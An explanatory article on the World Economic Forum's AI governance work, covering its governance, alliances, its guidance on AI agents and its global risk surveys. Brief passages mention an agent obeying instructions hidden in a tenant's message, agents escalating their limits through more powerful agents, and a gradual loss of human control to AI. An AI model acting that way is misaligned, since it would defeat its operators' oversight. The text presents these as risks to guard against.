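# The World Economic Forum's work on AI governance and its influence on AI policy

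## What the World Economic Forum is and how it came to work on AI

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a foundation in Geneva that brings together company executives, government officials and experts and publishes reports on the economy, technology and global risks. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded it in 1971. Most people know it for its annual meeting in the Swiss mountain town of Davos. Since 2016 it has also worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that guide how people build and use AI systems. It runs a technology policy centre, convenes the AI Governance Alliance, a membership group, tests guidance with governments, and ranks AI among other dangers in a yearly risk survey.

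The Forum cannot make law, and governments don't have to follow its publications. Any influence it has on AI policy comes from the people it gathers, the texts they draft and the officials who later use those texts. It is therefore useful to know who funds and runs the Forum.

### Legal form and money

The Forum is legally a Swiss foundation, which means it holds assets for a set purpose and has a board but no owners or voting members. No treaty created it, and states are not members of it as they are of the United Nations. It began as the European Management Forum, a gathering for Western European executives, and took its present name in 1987. According to the Austrian Parliament's background dossier *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum*, the Swiss government gave it the status of an "other international body" in 2015. This status recognises the Forum's international role but gives it no authority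 over governments.

Most of the money comes from companies. Partners are organisations that pay a yearly fee and take part in the Forum's projects, and they range from regional firms to the largest multinationals. In the Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), the chief executive reported a record 973 partners, up 5% in a year. In 2014 the Forum raised the yearly price of a "strategic partnership", its top tier, from 500,000 to 600,000 Swiss francs. Total revenue was about 440 million francs in the year to June 2024, and partnership fees were the largest part of it. Membership fees, charges for attending meetings and donations make up much of the rest.

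A partner's fee buys a place in meetings and working groups but no vote, because a foundation has no voting members. A company that wants to shape the Forum's work on AI therefore does so mainly by joining a project, lending staff or helping to write a report, rather than through formal governance. The checks on this influence are mostly internal. In the notes to its accounts, the Forum names two in-house groups, an Engagement Leadership Team and a Technology Steering Group, that vet partners and members and review project activities.

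### The board and the change of leadership

The World Economic Forum's 2025–2026 report listed 28 trustees, 16 of whom held posts at companies or investment firms (counting Al Gore, who was listed as both a former US vice-president and the chairman of an investment manager). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had two seats. Two other trustees, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Julie Sweet of the consultancy Accenture, run businesses that sell AI products or advice. None of the trustees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, the companies that build the best-known AI models.

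The other 12 included the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, the president of Singapore, Rwanda's technology minister, Queen Rania of Jordan and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. No one was listed as the head of a trade union or a campaigning group. The list came out on 1 September 2026 and still included Thomas Buberl, chief executive of the insurer Axa, although Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* (2026) had reported his departure three days earlier.

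The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* page states that trustees do not represent personal or professional interests in that role. This rule covers how trustees should behave once they are on the board, but it doesn't address who becomes a trustee.

The leadership has changed several times since the spring of 2025. Schwab resigned as chair and board member that April with immediate effect, and his vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, became interim chair (World Economic Forum, 2025). Whistleblowers had made allegations about the use of the Forum's resources. Schwab denied them, and an independent investigation later cleared him, according to the news agency report in Prokerala's *World Economic Forum board names Christine Lagarde as new chief*. Brabeck-Letmathe served until 12 August 2025. Three days later, the trustees elected two fellow trustees, BlackRock head Larry Fink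 and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, as co-chairs, according to the World Economic Forum.

Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister, resigned as president and chief executive of the World Economic Forum in February 2026 after eight and a half years. The Forum's co-chairs announced Alois Zwinggi, a member of its managing board, as interim successor, and by September his title no longer included "interim".

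On 4 December 2026 the board voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank. She would start in the second half of March 2027, and Fink and Hoffmann would stay on until then, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). The appointment still needs approval from the central bank's ethics committee and governing council. The Forum's rules limit trustees to nine years of service, but in November the Swiss business magazine Bilanz's *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026) pointed out that Lagarde and five other trustees had served ten or more. A Bloomberg report of 1 December, carried by The National as *Christine Lagarde set to become WEF chairwoman this week* (2026), linked her appointment to a change in the board's rules.

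### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

The Forum's interest in AI grew out of Schwab's broader argument that the world was entering a "Fourth Industrial Revolution". He made this argument in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015 and in a book the Forum published the next month. In his account, the first revolution used water and steam to mechanise production, the second used electricity for mass production, and the third used electronics and computing to automate production. The fourth builds on the third and combines digital, physical and biological technologies. Schwab's list of these technologies starts with AI and includes robotics, self-driving vehicles, 3D printing, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Forum made the Fourth Industrial Revolution the theme of its 2016 meeting in Davos.

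Schwab gave three reasons for treating this as a new revolution rather than a continuation of the last one. Breakthroughs were arriving at an exponential pace, while earlier ones had come at a linear pace. They were also disrupting almost every industry in every country, and changing whole systems of production, management and government. The economist Jeremy Rifkin replied in January 2016 that this was still the digital revolution, since digital technology had been fast and far-reaching from the beginning. Rifkin has a fair point about the numbering, but the Forum's later AI work relies on Schwab's claim about speed and depends little on whether the revolution is the third or the fourth.

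Schwab wrote about AI mostly in relation to work and business. In the essay, he credits recent progress in AI to growing computing power and large amounts of data, and he expects the labour market to split into low-skill, low-pay and high-skill, high-pay jobs. The book reports a 2015 survey in which the Forum asked about 800 executives and experts what they expected by 2025. About three-quarters thought that AI would carry out 30% of corporate audits, and 45% expected an AI system on a company's board of directors.

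Schwab also briefly discusses the longer-term danger. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors on whether people will be able to control advanced AI at all, and describes OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that had opened a few weeks earlier, as an interesting development. The book's proposals are about how governments should regulate technology in general, rather than about this danger.

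### Multistakeholder governance

Those proposals rely on multistakeholder governance, which the Forum had favoured for years. In this approach, companies, governments, academics and civil society make rules or guidance together. In an ordinary treaty negotiation, governments draft and vote on the text, and companies lobby from outside. Multistakeholder governance had a well-known precedent in the running of the internet, where engineers, companies and public bodies have long worked together to settle technical questions such as the allocation of domain names. Schwab came to the idea from management theory. In a 1971 book, published the year the Forum began, Schwab argued that a company's managers must serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including workers, customers and the surrounding community as well as shareholders.

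The first of the Forum's two main arguments for applying this to AI is that technology moves faster than law. In his essay, Schwab describes public decision-making as a product of the second industrial revolution, when officials had time to study an issue and then write a rule for it from the top down. A rule written that way for a fast-moving technology may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Schwab proposed "agile" governance, a term borrowed from software development. Regulators would issue guidance early, watch what happens and revise it. The Forum went further in a 2018 white paper, describing policy-making as a job no longer confined to governments.

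The worry about speed has some basis. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they then added obligations for general-purpose models to a text first designed around specific uses of AI. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its obligations were to apply later.

The second part of the case is that companies have the expertise. The people who know what an AI system does, how it fails and what a given safeguard costs mostly work for the firms that build or install it. On this view, a regulator who leaves them out will write ineffective rules. The Forum makes a similar point about its work in general, describing today's problems as "too complex and fast-moving for any one organization, country or sector" to solve.

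Companies' expertise alone does not show that they should help draft the rules. Officials can learn what companies know through hearings, consultations and compulsory disclosure, and then write the rules themselves. To justify joint drafting, the Forum also has to assume that companies will share information more freely as co-authors than as witnesses, and that the public gains more from this than it loses by letting regulated firms shape the text. Critics of the model mostly attack the second assumption.

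### The Centre and its borrowed staff

In October 2016, the Forum announced the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the Centre), an institution to put these ideas into practice. It opened in March 2017 in the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco, near the technology companies the Forum hoped to work with. Its head was Murat Sönmez, previously an executive at the software company TIBCO, and Benioff became its first chair. Its first subjects included AI and machine learning, drones, blockchain, self-driving vehicles, precision medicine and the flow of data across borders.

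The Centre was meant to produce guidance that was more usable than a conference report. A project team would pick a narrow problem, such as how a ministry should buy AI software, and draft guidance on it with officials and companies. A government would then test the draft in a policy pilot, and the Centre would offer the revised version to other countries.

Much of the Centre's work was done by project fellows, who were officials or company employees lent by their employers for a single project. On the AI purchasing project, for example, a fellow from the British government's Office for AI worked with fellows from Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk. The arrangement gave a fairly small organisation specialists it would have struggled to hire, and it gave governments direct contact with the people drafting the guidance. It also meant that firms with AI products or consulting services to sell to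 governments had employees on the team drafting advice on how governments should buy AI. While Salesforce's fellow worked on the project, the company's chief executive chaired the Centre and sat on the Forum's board. These ties show how little separated the Forum's staff from its partners, though they don't show that Salesforce swayed the guidance in its favour.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister and former judge who had moved to Texas, led the AI work from 2017. She had overseen ethics at Lucid, an AI company in Austin, and was one of the first people to hold such a job. The early projects reflected her background in law and human rights, dealing more with public purchasing, children's use of AI and facial recognition than with the technical safety of advanced models. She left in 2023, as generative AI was turning AI from a specialist subject into one of the main topics at Davos.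 Cathy Li has led the AI staff since then, and by mid-2025 her title was Head of AI, Data and Metaverse.

### From one centre to a network

The Forum soon began setting up similar centres abroad. In 2018 it set up an affiliated centre in Japan with the country's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and a Tokyo think tank, and one in India followed that October. In its 2025–2026 report, the Forum counted 23 independent national and thematic centres in what it calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network. It launched five of them at Davos in January 2026: two in the United Arab Emirates and one each in France, India and the United Kingdom. These five work on AI innovation, cyber resilience, the energy transition and frontier technologies. The report places the network in Asia, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East but does not mention Africa, although the Forum had earlier opened centres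 in Rwanda and South Africa.

The centres are largely independent of the Forum. A local host signs an agreement with the Forum, then typically finds the money, hires the staff and picks projects that suit its own priorities. The Forum supplies its name, its methods and contact with the other centres. Hosts are often public bodies. The Dubai Future Foundation, a government agency, hosts an Emirati centre, and South Africa's centre is in the state research council. Other centres have business backing, such as the Turkish one, which an association of metal-industry employers set up. The number of centres, 23, is therefore a better measure of how widely the Forum's brand has spread than of the size of its own staff or budget, and the host government may have shaped a policy from one of these centres much more than the Forum did.

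The Forum's own AI team no longer uses the old name. In the Forum's 2024–2025 list of executives, a managing director, Jeremy Jurgens, was responsible for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the chief technology officer, Stephan Mergenthaler, was also head of AI. A year later, Li was listed as head of a Centre for AI Excellence, one of 11 thematic centres the Forum now runs, and Mergenthaler's title no longer mentioned AI. Nobody on the newer list has the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in their title. This is weak evidence that it has closed, since the newer list also omits most managing directors' portfolios. But it is fairly clear that the Forum's AI staff are now based in the Centre for AI Excellence, and that "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is now mainly the name of the network abroad.

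## The Forum's AI alliances, expert councils and guidance

Apart from its trials with governments, the Forum does most of its AI work through alliances, which are membership groups run by Forum staff. Companies, ministries, universities and charities send people to an alliance's working groups. Forum staff and a consultancy turn the discussions into a report, which a steering committee of senior figures reviews. The report is not binding, even on the members who contributed to it.

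### The Global AI Action Alliance

In 2019 the Forum set up a Global AI Council to steer its AI work, with members including Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi and Microsoft's Brad Smith, according to VentureBeat. The Global AI Action Alliance followed in January 2021, with more than 100 companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and universities. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds AI projects, co-chaired it. The foundation funded the alliance with $500,000. The steering committee also included people from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and UNESCO, along with Sharan Burrow, head of the International Trade Union Confederation.

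The World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) counted more than 175 organisations that had already published ethical principles for AI. The alliance was meant to help people apply such principles by having members compare tools for ethical AI, try them out and spread the ones that worked. IBM offered its in-house ethics process as a model, along with consulting expertise. Krishna's case for the alliance was partly commercial. He said in Devex's *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* that AI could unlock about $14 trillion in economic value by 2035, but that a lack of trust was holding it back.

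It is hard to find much that the alliance produced. Its members took part in a workshop for a paper on bias in AI that the Forum published in June 2022. The alliance seems to have lapsed some time after that without public notice. When the Forum launched a new alliance in June 2023, it said this one "expands on the existing framework" but didn't name the old one.

### The AI Governance Alliance

ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and the new alliance focused on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. It grew out of a three-day summit that the Forum and AI Commons, a non-profit, hosted for more than 100 people at the Centre in the Presidio in April 2023. *Breaking Down Barriers* (World Economic Forum, 2023) lists a Hong Kong professor, the director of AI Commons and employees of IBM and LinkedIn as the four co-chairs.

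The AI Governance Alliance launched on 15 June 2023 with three workstreams. One, on safe systems and technologies, was mainly for people who build AI models. Another covered how companies apply AI, and the third covered governance and regulation. The announcement by the World Economic Forum (2023) included four outside endorsements, all from technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM.

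Membership grew quickly. In *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, counted over 200 organisations and "thought leaders" by January 2024. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*, which uses the alliance's present name and has a timeline running to June 2026, gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations. Another undated page, the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, gives more than 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. The larger figures may be newer. All of these figures measure how many people the Forum can reach, and a member may do no more than attend a meeting.

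The steering committee is much smaller. The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* lists 15 people who "advise on and review the outputs of the Alliance". Ten come from companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and Google, which has two seats. Three are ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and two are professors, from Oxford and Tsinghua. The big AI developers, which have no one on the Forum's board of trustees, are therefore well placed to comment on its AI guidance. The Forum describes the alliance as including civil society, but nobody on this list represents a union or a campaigning group, unlike the 2021 committee, which included Burrow.

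Knowledge partners, companies that help the Forum research and draft reports, do much of the writing. IBM and Accenture had this role at the start, according to the Technical University of Munich's notice *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. Later partners include Capgemini, KPMG and Bain, whose chairman is on the steering committee.

The World Economic Forum's report *AI Agents in Action* (2025) illustrates how the work is divided. It lists a project team of one Forum employee and five people from Capgemini. It also thanks about 70 outsiders, including staff of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Huawei and Tencent, academics, and a few people from AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. Only one of the outsiders worked for a government ministry, Ukraine's digital ministry. A disclaimer says the findings don't necessarily represent the views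 of the Forum or of all its members and partners, so a company can help to write a safeguard without committing to adopt it.

### Guidance on generative AI

The alliance's founding text was the Presidio Recommendations, a list of 30 from the April 2023 summit. Some concern honesty towards users. The Irish Computer Society's *WEF Publishes Recommendations on Generative AI* (2023) highlights two of these, disclosing where AI is in use and tracing AI-made content to its source. The recommendations also call for auditing and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults before other people do. Others concern access, such as new centres where poorer countries and smaller institutions could share data and computing power.

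Few people would object to any of this in general terms. It is harder to agree on how much testing is enough, who sees the results and what happens to a developer that skips it, and the Forum can't force anyone to settle these questions.

Three briefing papers followed in January 2024, one for each workstream. The first, written with IBM Consulting, introduced the Presidio AI Framework. One firm trains a generative model, another adapts it, and a third builds it into a product. The framework divides this life cycle into stages and sets guardrails for each, so that every party knows which risks it is responsible for. The paper also recommends that developers look for problems early, because a fault in the original model can spread to every product built on it. For example, a firm that trains a model on medical records should address privacy risks before release rather than leave them to each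 hospital that buys a product. The framework is more useful than a list of principles because it specifies who should act and when.

The second paper, also with IBM Consulting, explained how companies could get value from generative AI and recommended judging each proposed use separately. The third, with Accenture, compared national approaches to regulation and recommended international coordination and common standards to keep the rules from diverging.

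*Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, published in October 2024, gives governments fuller advice, which the Forum calls a "360° approach". Governments should first apply existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and consumer protection, and look for gaps. They should then involve companies, researchers and the public in governance and share knowledge between ministries. Finally, they should prepare for future developments by improving their foresight, keeping rules easy to revise and working with other countries. The first step is the most practical, because a regulator can often act under existing law years before a new AI statute takes effect. The third step largely repeats Schwab's idea of "agile" governance.

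### An AI agent, step by step

By the end of 2024 the alliance had turned to AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out with other software. A primer written with Capgemini came out that December. *AI Agents in Action*, published on 27 November 2025, gives fuller guidance, mainly for organisations that adopt agents rather than the companies that build them. It takes adopters through classification, evaluation, risk assessment and governance.

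Suppose a housing association wants an agent to arrange repairs. Tenants write to it about broken boilers and dripping taps. It reads each message, looks up the flat, picks a contractor and books a visit, and it can spend up to £300 a job. The association begins by describing the agent along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | The repairs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the agent does | Turns repair requests into bookings |
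| Role | Narrow or general tasks | Specialist |
| Predictability | Whether the same input gives the same output | Low: it may answer the same message differently |
| Autonomy | How far it decides what to do and when | Medium: it picks the contractor and the time |
| Authority | What it has permission to do | Medium: it reads tenants' records and spends money |
| Use case | The field it works in | Housing maintenance |
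| Environment | How simple or changeable the setting is | Fairly complex: messages are vague and contractors cancel |

The distinction between autonomy and authority is the most useful part of this scheme. The association could let the agent plan freely but reduce its authority, for instance by allowing it to propose bookings but not spend money. That lowers the risk without changing the underlying model.

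Evaluation comes next. The supplier checks the agent's basic abilities, and the association then runs it in a sandbox, a test copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm. It might feed in 500 old requests and compare the agent's bookings with those its staff made. The measures include the success rate, the time taken, the types of error and how often the agent uses its software tools correctly. The association should also try awkward cases, such as a tenant who complains about a cupboard door and mentions a smell of gas in the last line. If the results are good, the agent handles real requests under close supervision before full use.

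Risk assessment has five steps. First, the association defines the context, including how much risk it will accept, perhaps a few wasted visits a month but no missed gas leaks. Second, it identifies what could go wrong. The agent might miss an emergency, reveal one tenant's details to another, or obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a message to get free work done. Third, it uses the test results to analyse how likely and how harmful each failure would be. Fourth, it evaluates the failures by ranking them against the limits it set. Fifth, it manages them, for example by sending every message that mentions gas, fire or flooding straight to a person, and works out what risk remains.

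The last stage, governance, begins with safeguards that the World Economic Forum recommends for every agent. The repairs agent should have its own identifier and access only to the records it needs, and everything it does should be logged. The association should check what data protection law requires, and staff must be able to take over bookings if the agent fails. More powerful agents need closer supervision. For costly jobs, the association might keep a "human in the loop", who approves each booking before it goes ahead. For dripping taps, it might choose a "human on the loop", who watches the agent and can step in.

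This is a sensible order of work, and a small organisation with no AI specialists would probably do better with it than without it. But the Forum and Capgemini give no figures for acceptable risk. They acknowledge that setting clear limits "remains a central challenge" and leave it to the adopter, so two housing associations could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. The classification also depends heavily on judgement. One worked example in the report labels a robot vacuum cleaner "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but adds that it may take unspecified routes.

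### Permission in writing

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum published the sequel, *AI Agents in Action*, again with Capgemini. The alliance's members had found in practice that organisations could describe what an agent was able to do but had no consistent way to decide what it was allowed to do. To address this, the paper proposes that organisations write a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each use of an agent.

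The profile's seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its setting, its authority, the technical controls, the test evidence, a record of monitoring and incidents, and the signatures of the people responsible. For the repairs agent, the profile would state the £300 limit, list the events that need a person's approval, name the manager who answers for the results and set a date for review. If the association wanted to raise the limit to £1,000, it would need fresh evidence and a new approval.

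The playbook also has a rule that when one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose the repairs agent asks a finance agent to pay a contractor, and the finance agent can normally pay up to £5,000. On this job it can pay only £300, the repairs agent's limit. Without this rule, an agent could get round its own limits by asking a more powerful one to act for it. The playbook warns that a group of agents can still break a policy even when each has passed its own checks.

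The playbook treats human approval more sceptically than the earlier report did. It warns that people who approve hundreds of actions a day get tired and begin to trust the machine, and that an agent may act faster than anyone can review. It recommends rotating the approvers, saving their attention for consequential actions and testing them on cases where the right answer is known. These warnings matter because so much of the 2025 guidance relied on a person stepping in.

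This text seems the easiest of the alliance's publications for an outsider to check, because following it produces a record that an auditor or regulator could ask to see. The Forum suggests that parts of the profile could serve as evidence of human oversight under the EU's AI Act. But the profile is voluntary, and the organisation that wants to use the agent writes and approves it.

### A new name and a wider programme

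Between the two agent reports, the AI Governance Alliance became the AI Global Alliance. The report of 27 November 2025 still uses the old name. The new one was in use by 20 January 2026, when the Forum and Bain published *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, a paper on how countries should invest in AI, so the change probably came in those eight weeks. The Forum's account of the alliance's history gives no reason for the change and uses the new name even for the 2023 launch. Both names are abbreviated as AIGA.

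Dropping "governance" fits what the alliance now publishes. Its timeline lists 15 reports or series of reports from January 2024 to June 2026. Going by their titles and stated aims, governance was the main subject of two of the three from 2024, two of the five from 2025 and one of the seven from the first half of 2026. The 2026 count rises to two if it includes a May paper on "digital embassies", which is partly about trust and partly about infrastructure. Other 2026 titles include *Proof over Promise*, on companies that have put AI to work, and *The AI-First Operating System*, on business models.

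The alliance's publications have shifted towards adoption and competitiveness, though the sample is small. It still publishes about as much on governance as before, and the growth has come from other subjects. Its workstreams have shifted too. Two of the original three were about safety or regulation, compared with two of the seven tracks the Forum now lists. "Safe Systems and Technologies" has become "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities". In its latest annual report, the Forum lists the steering committee's subjects as "AI competitiveness, governance and real-world impact".

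Only the emphasis changed, since business was part of the plan from the start. In the 2023 launch announcement, the Forum already promised to maximise the economic value of generative AI, and one of the first three briefing papers was about unlocking that value. The Forum took up competitiveness in January 2025, when it and KPMG published a "blueprint" with nine objectives for national AI economies. The World Economic Forum's *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) presented the blueprint as a way to share AI's benefits more evenly between countries. That is a reasonable goal for a government, but a different one from making AI systems safe.

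### Expert councils and toolkits

The Forum also takes advice from Global Future Councils, panels of experts on a single subject. It set them up in 2016 to replace an earlier set of councils. The Forum invites members from companies, universities, governments and civil society to serve for a fixed term. A council is much smaller than an alliance and has no member organisations, so its main product is a paper.

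Forum councils on different subjects have addressed AI. In 2018 the council on human rights published *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*, asking companies to include affected groups in design, make decisions understandable and give people a way to seek redress. The Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity returned to bias in June 2022 with *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in AI*. Over ten months its members met monthly, interviewed people anonymously and held the workshop with the Global AI Action Alliance. They mapped where bias can enter at each stage of building an AI system and proposed good practice for each stage (World Economic Forum, 2022). Those who spoke for the blueprint included the founder of Māori Lab, the head of a small non-profit, AIandYou, and a partner at Boston Consulting Group. They were a broader group than the alliance's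 steering committee is today, although a council has less reach and its paper is not binding either.

Before the alliance existed, the Forum's AI team also wrote toolkits for particular users. A 2020 toolkit for company boards gives directors questions to ask managers about AI strategy, ethics and risk. *Chatbots RESET*, from the same year, sets out principles for chatbots that give health advice and steps that developers, health providers and regulators can take to apply them. A 2021 toolkit on hiring and other personnel work has one checklist for planning and another for assessing a specific product before buying it. The children's toolkit (2022) proposes a label for AI toys and apps, similar to the nutrition panel on food, that would show parents the intended age, whether the product has a camera or microphone, and how it uses data. These toolkits are narrower than the alliance's reports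 and easier to act on. Following them is still voluntary, so parents will see the label only if the manufacturer decides to print it.

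## AI in the Forum's surveys of global risks and jobs

Besides writing guidance, the Forum runs surveys that make news around the world. The *Global Risks Report*, published every year since 2006, ranks global dangers. The *Future of Jobs Report*, published every two or three years, collects employers' plans for their workforces. AI now features prominently in both.

### How the risk survey works

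The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, a yearly opinion survey. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 from its network of executives, academics, officials and people in civil society. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and any that took less than two minutes. The sample is not random, and outsiders can't work out a response rate because the Forum doesn't give the number of people it invited.

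Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America, and under 6% in sub-Saharan Africa.

Respondents see a list of 33 risks, each of which could harm a large share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. One is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which covers intended and unintended negative consequences of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Respondents estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranks the risks for each period by their simple average score. These rankings are based on scores from 1,105 people, fewer than the headline figure of "over 1,300".

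In a separate question about the current year, respondents choose the single risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counts the choices.

The average scores are close together, so a small difference can move a risk several places in the ranking. Over two years, disruptions to critical infrastructure came 22nd with 3.69 and AI came 30th with 3.50. If one respondent in five had scored AI one point higher, its average would have been 3.70 and it would have come 22nd. Over ten years, AI came fifth with 5.28 and societal polarisation came ninth with 5.12.

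Neighbouring risks between 22nd and 30th place are about 0.02 points apart on average. Even in a random sample of 1,100 people, AI's average score would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so a move of two or three places from one year to the next means very little. The 1.78-point difference between AI's two-year and ten-year scores is far too large to be noise.

### AI in the rankings since 2017

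The 2017 edition included a part on emerging technologies, with a chapter on AI. Respondents compared 12 technologies and judged AI and robotics the most likely to have harmful consequences over the next decade and the most in need of better governance. The comparison did not include risks such as wars or floods.

In the 2022 edition, AI did not yet have its own place on the main list. It was part of "adverse tech advances", which ranked eighth among risks over the next ten years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). That category also included biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and other technologies, so its rank does not show how much respondents feared AI in particular.

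The Forum separated AI from other "frontier technologies" in the 2024 edition of its global risks survey, after the release of ChatGPT. AI ranked sixth among risks over the next ten years, and the other frontier technologies ranked 24th. This suggests that AI accounted for most of the concern about these technologies, at least by then.

| Edition | Responses used | AI, two years | AI, ten years | Misinformation, two years | Misinformation, ten years |
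|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | 29th of 34 | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | 909 | 31st of 33 | 6th | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 1,302 | 30th of 33 | 5th | 2nd | 4th |

AI's ranks have barely changed in three editions. The latest ranks are based on opinions from late summer 2025, so they don't reflect later developments in AI.

### Why AI ranks low now and high later

The Forum emphasises that AI climbs further between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk, from 30th to fifth. Biodiversity loss climbs only one place less, from 26th to second, and its score increases more than AI's.

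The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see harm from AI as still fairly distant, or they may count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The first explanation fits the scores, since about half of respondents gave AI a 6 or 7 over ten years but only about a tenth did so over two years. The second is also plausible, because a respondent who expects AI to help hackers could count that worry under "cyber insecurity", which ranked sixth over two years. The survey can't show which explanation is right because respondents weren't asked to explain their scores.

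AI ranked eighth among risks for 2026, ahead of cyber insecurity and inequality, but 30th over two years. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI for 2026. Respondents each picked one risk for that question, whereas the two-year ranking uses average scores, so a small group that is very worried can raise a risk's 2026 rank while hardly affecting its average.

The Forum's Executive Opinion Survey of over 11,000 business leaders, which covers risks to their own countries over the next two years, also shows more immediate concern about AI in some places. Business leaders ranked AI as the top risk in three of the 116 economies and among the top five in 20. It ranked fourth in South-Eastern Asia as a whole.

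### The 2026 chapter on AI

The Forum discussed AI at length in the 2024 edition, mainly the concentration of power in a few companies, unequal access to the technology and its use in war. The chapter "AI at large" in the 2026 edition covers what could go wrong over ten years if AI spreads through the whole economy.

In the Forum's negative scenario, AI makes firms more productive but puts people out of work. Owners of capital and highly skilled workers gain, while others compete for fewer and worse-paid jobs. Unemployment shrinks tax revenue, so heavily indebted governments have less money to help. The Forum suggests that the political reaction could be strongest once managers and professionals lose their jobs, and it imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work.

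The Forum also worries that, even if governments replace people's lost income, people could lose their sense of purpose, think less critically and no longer agree on basic facts. It calls a loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. In its account, this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities, if companies and governments handed over one task after another until people had little influence left over the economy or politics. Using AI agents to develop better agents would add to the danger, because the companies running them might no longer understand how the agents work.

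The last part concerns weapons. An automated warning system might mistake a missile test for an attack and set off another country's automated defences before any leader could step in. Fear that rivals will move first also gives each country a reason to deploy quickly and test less.

The Forum recommends retraining, stronger social protection and common minimum standards for safety and transparency, especially for military uses. It acknowledges that such standards would need cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. The scenarios are useful as a list of things to prepare for, but they come mostly from interviews, workshops and other people's research. The survey's ranking justifies including a chapter on AI, but the survey provides very little evidence for the chapter's claims.

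### Misinformation and the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked "misinformation and disinformation" as the top risk over two years, up from 16th a year earlier. This result did the most to link the risk survey with AI, although the category is broader than AI. The Forum defined it as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks and shifts public opinion towards distrust of facts and authority, which could include a politician's lie or a misleading headline as well as an AI-made video. The separate category for AI ranked 29th on the same list.

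The Forum still presented the result as mainly about AI. In the chapter on false information, it wrote that easy-to-use AI models had already led to an explosion of fake content, and that this could disrupt elections in which nearly three billion people would vote. Saadia Zahidi, the managing director responsible for the report, made a similar argument in Insurance Business' *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns*. She pointed to how fast people could make synthetic content, how little of it was labeled and how few voters knew about the problem.

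For its question about the current year, 2024, the Forum used a separate list of 20 risks and let respondents pick up to five. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second, chosen by 53%, behind extreme weather at 66%. Having this separate question made the results easier to confuse, because the broader category of misinformation and disinformation came first on another list.

Some newspapers combined AI and misinformation into a single risk, which does not match what the respondents ranked first. International Business Times UK ran the headline *AI-Powered Misinformation Is The World's Biggest Short-Term Threat, Claims New Report*, and China Daily's *WEF highlights misinformation threat* (2024) described misinformation "driven by artificial intelligence" as the biggest short-term risk to the global economy.

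The business leaders in the Executive Opinion Survey were less uniformly worried about misinformation. It was the top national risk in India, but sixth in the United States, 11th in Britain and Mexico, and 22nd in South Africa. All five countries had elections coming up.

Later studies found much less AI-made deception than the warnings had implied. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, with no sign that these had changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta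 reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections in 2024.

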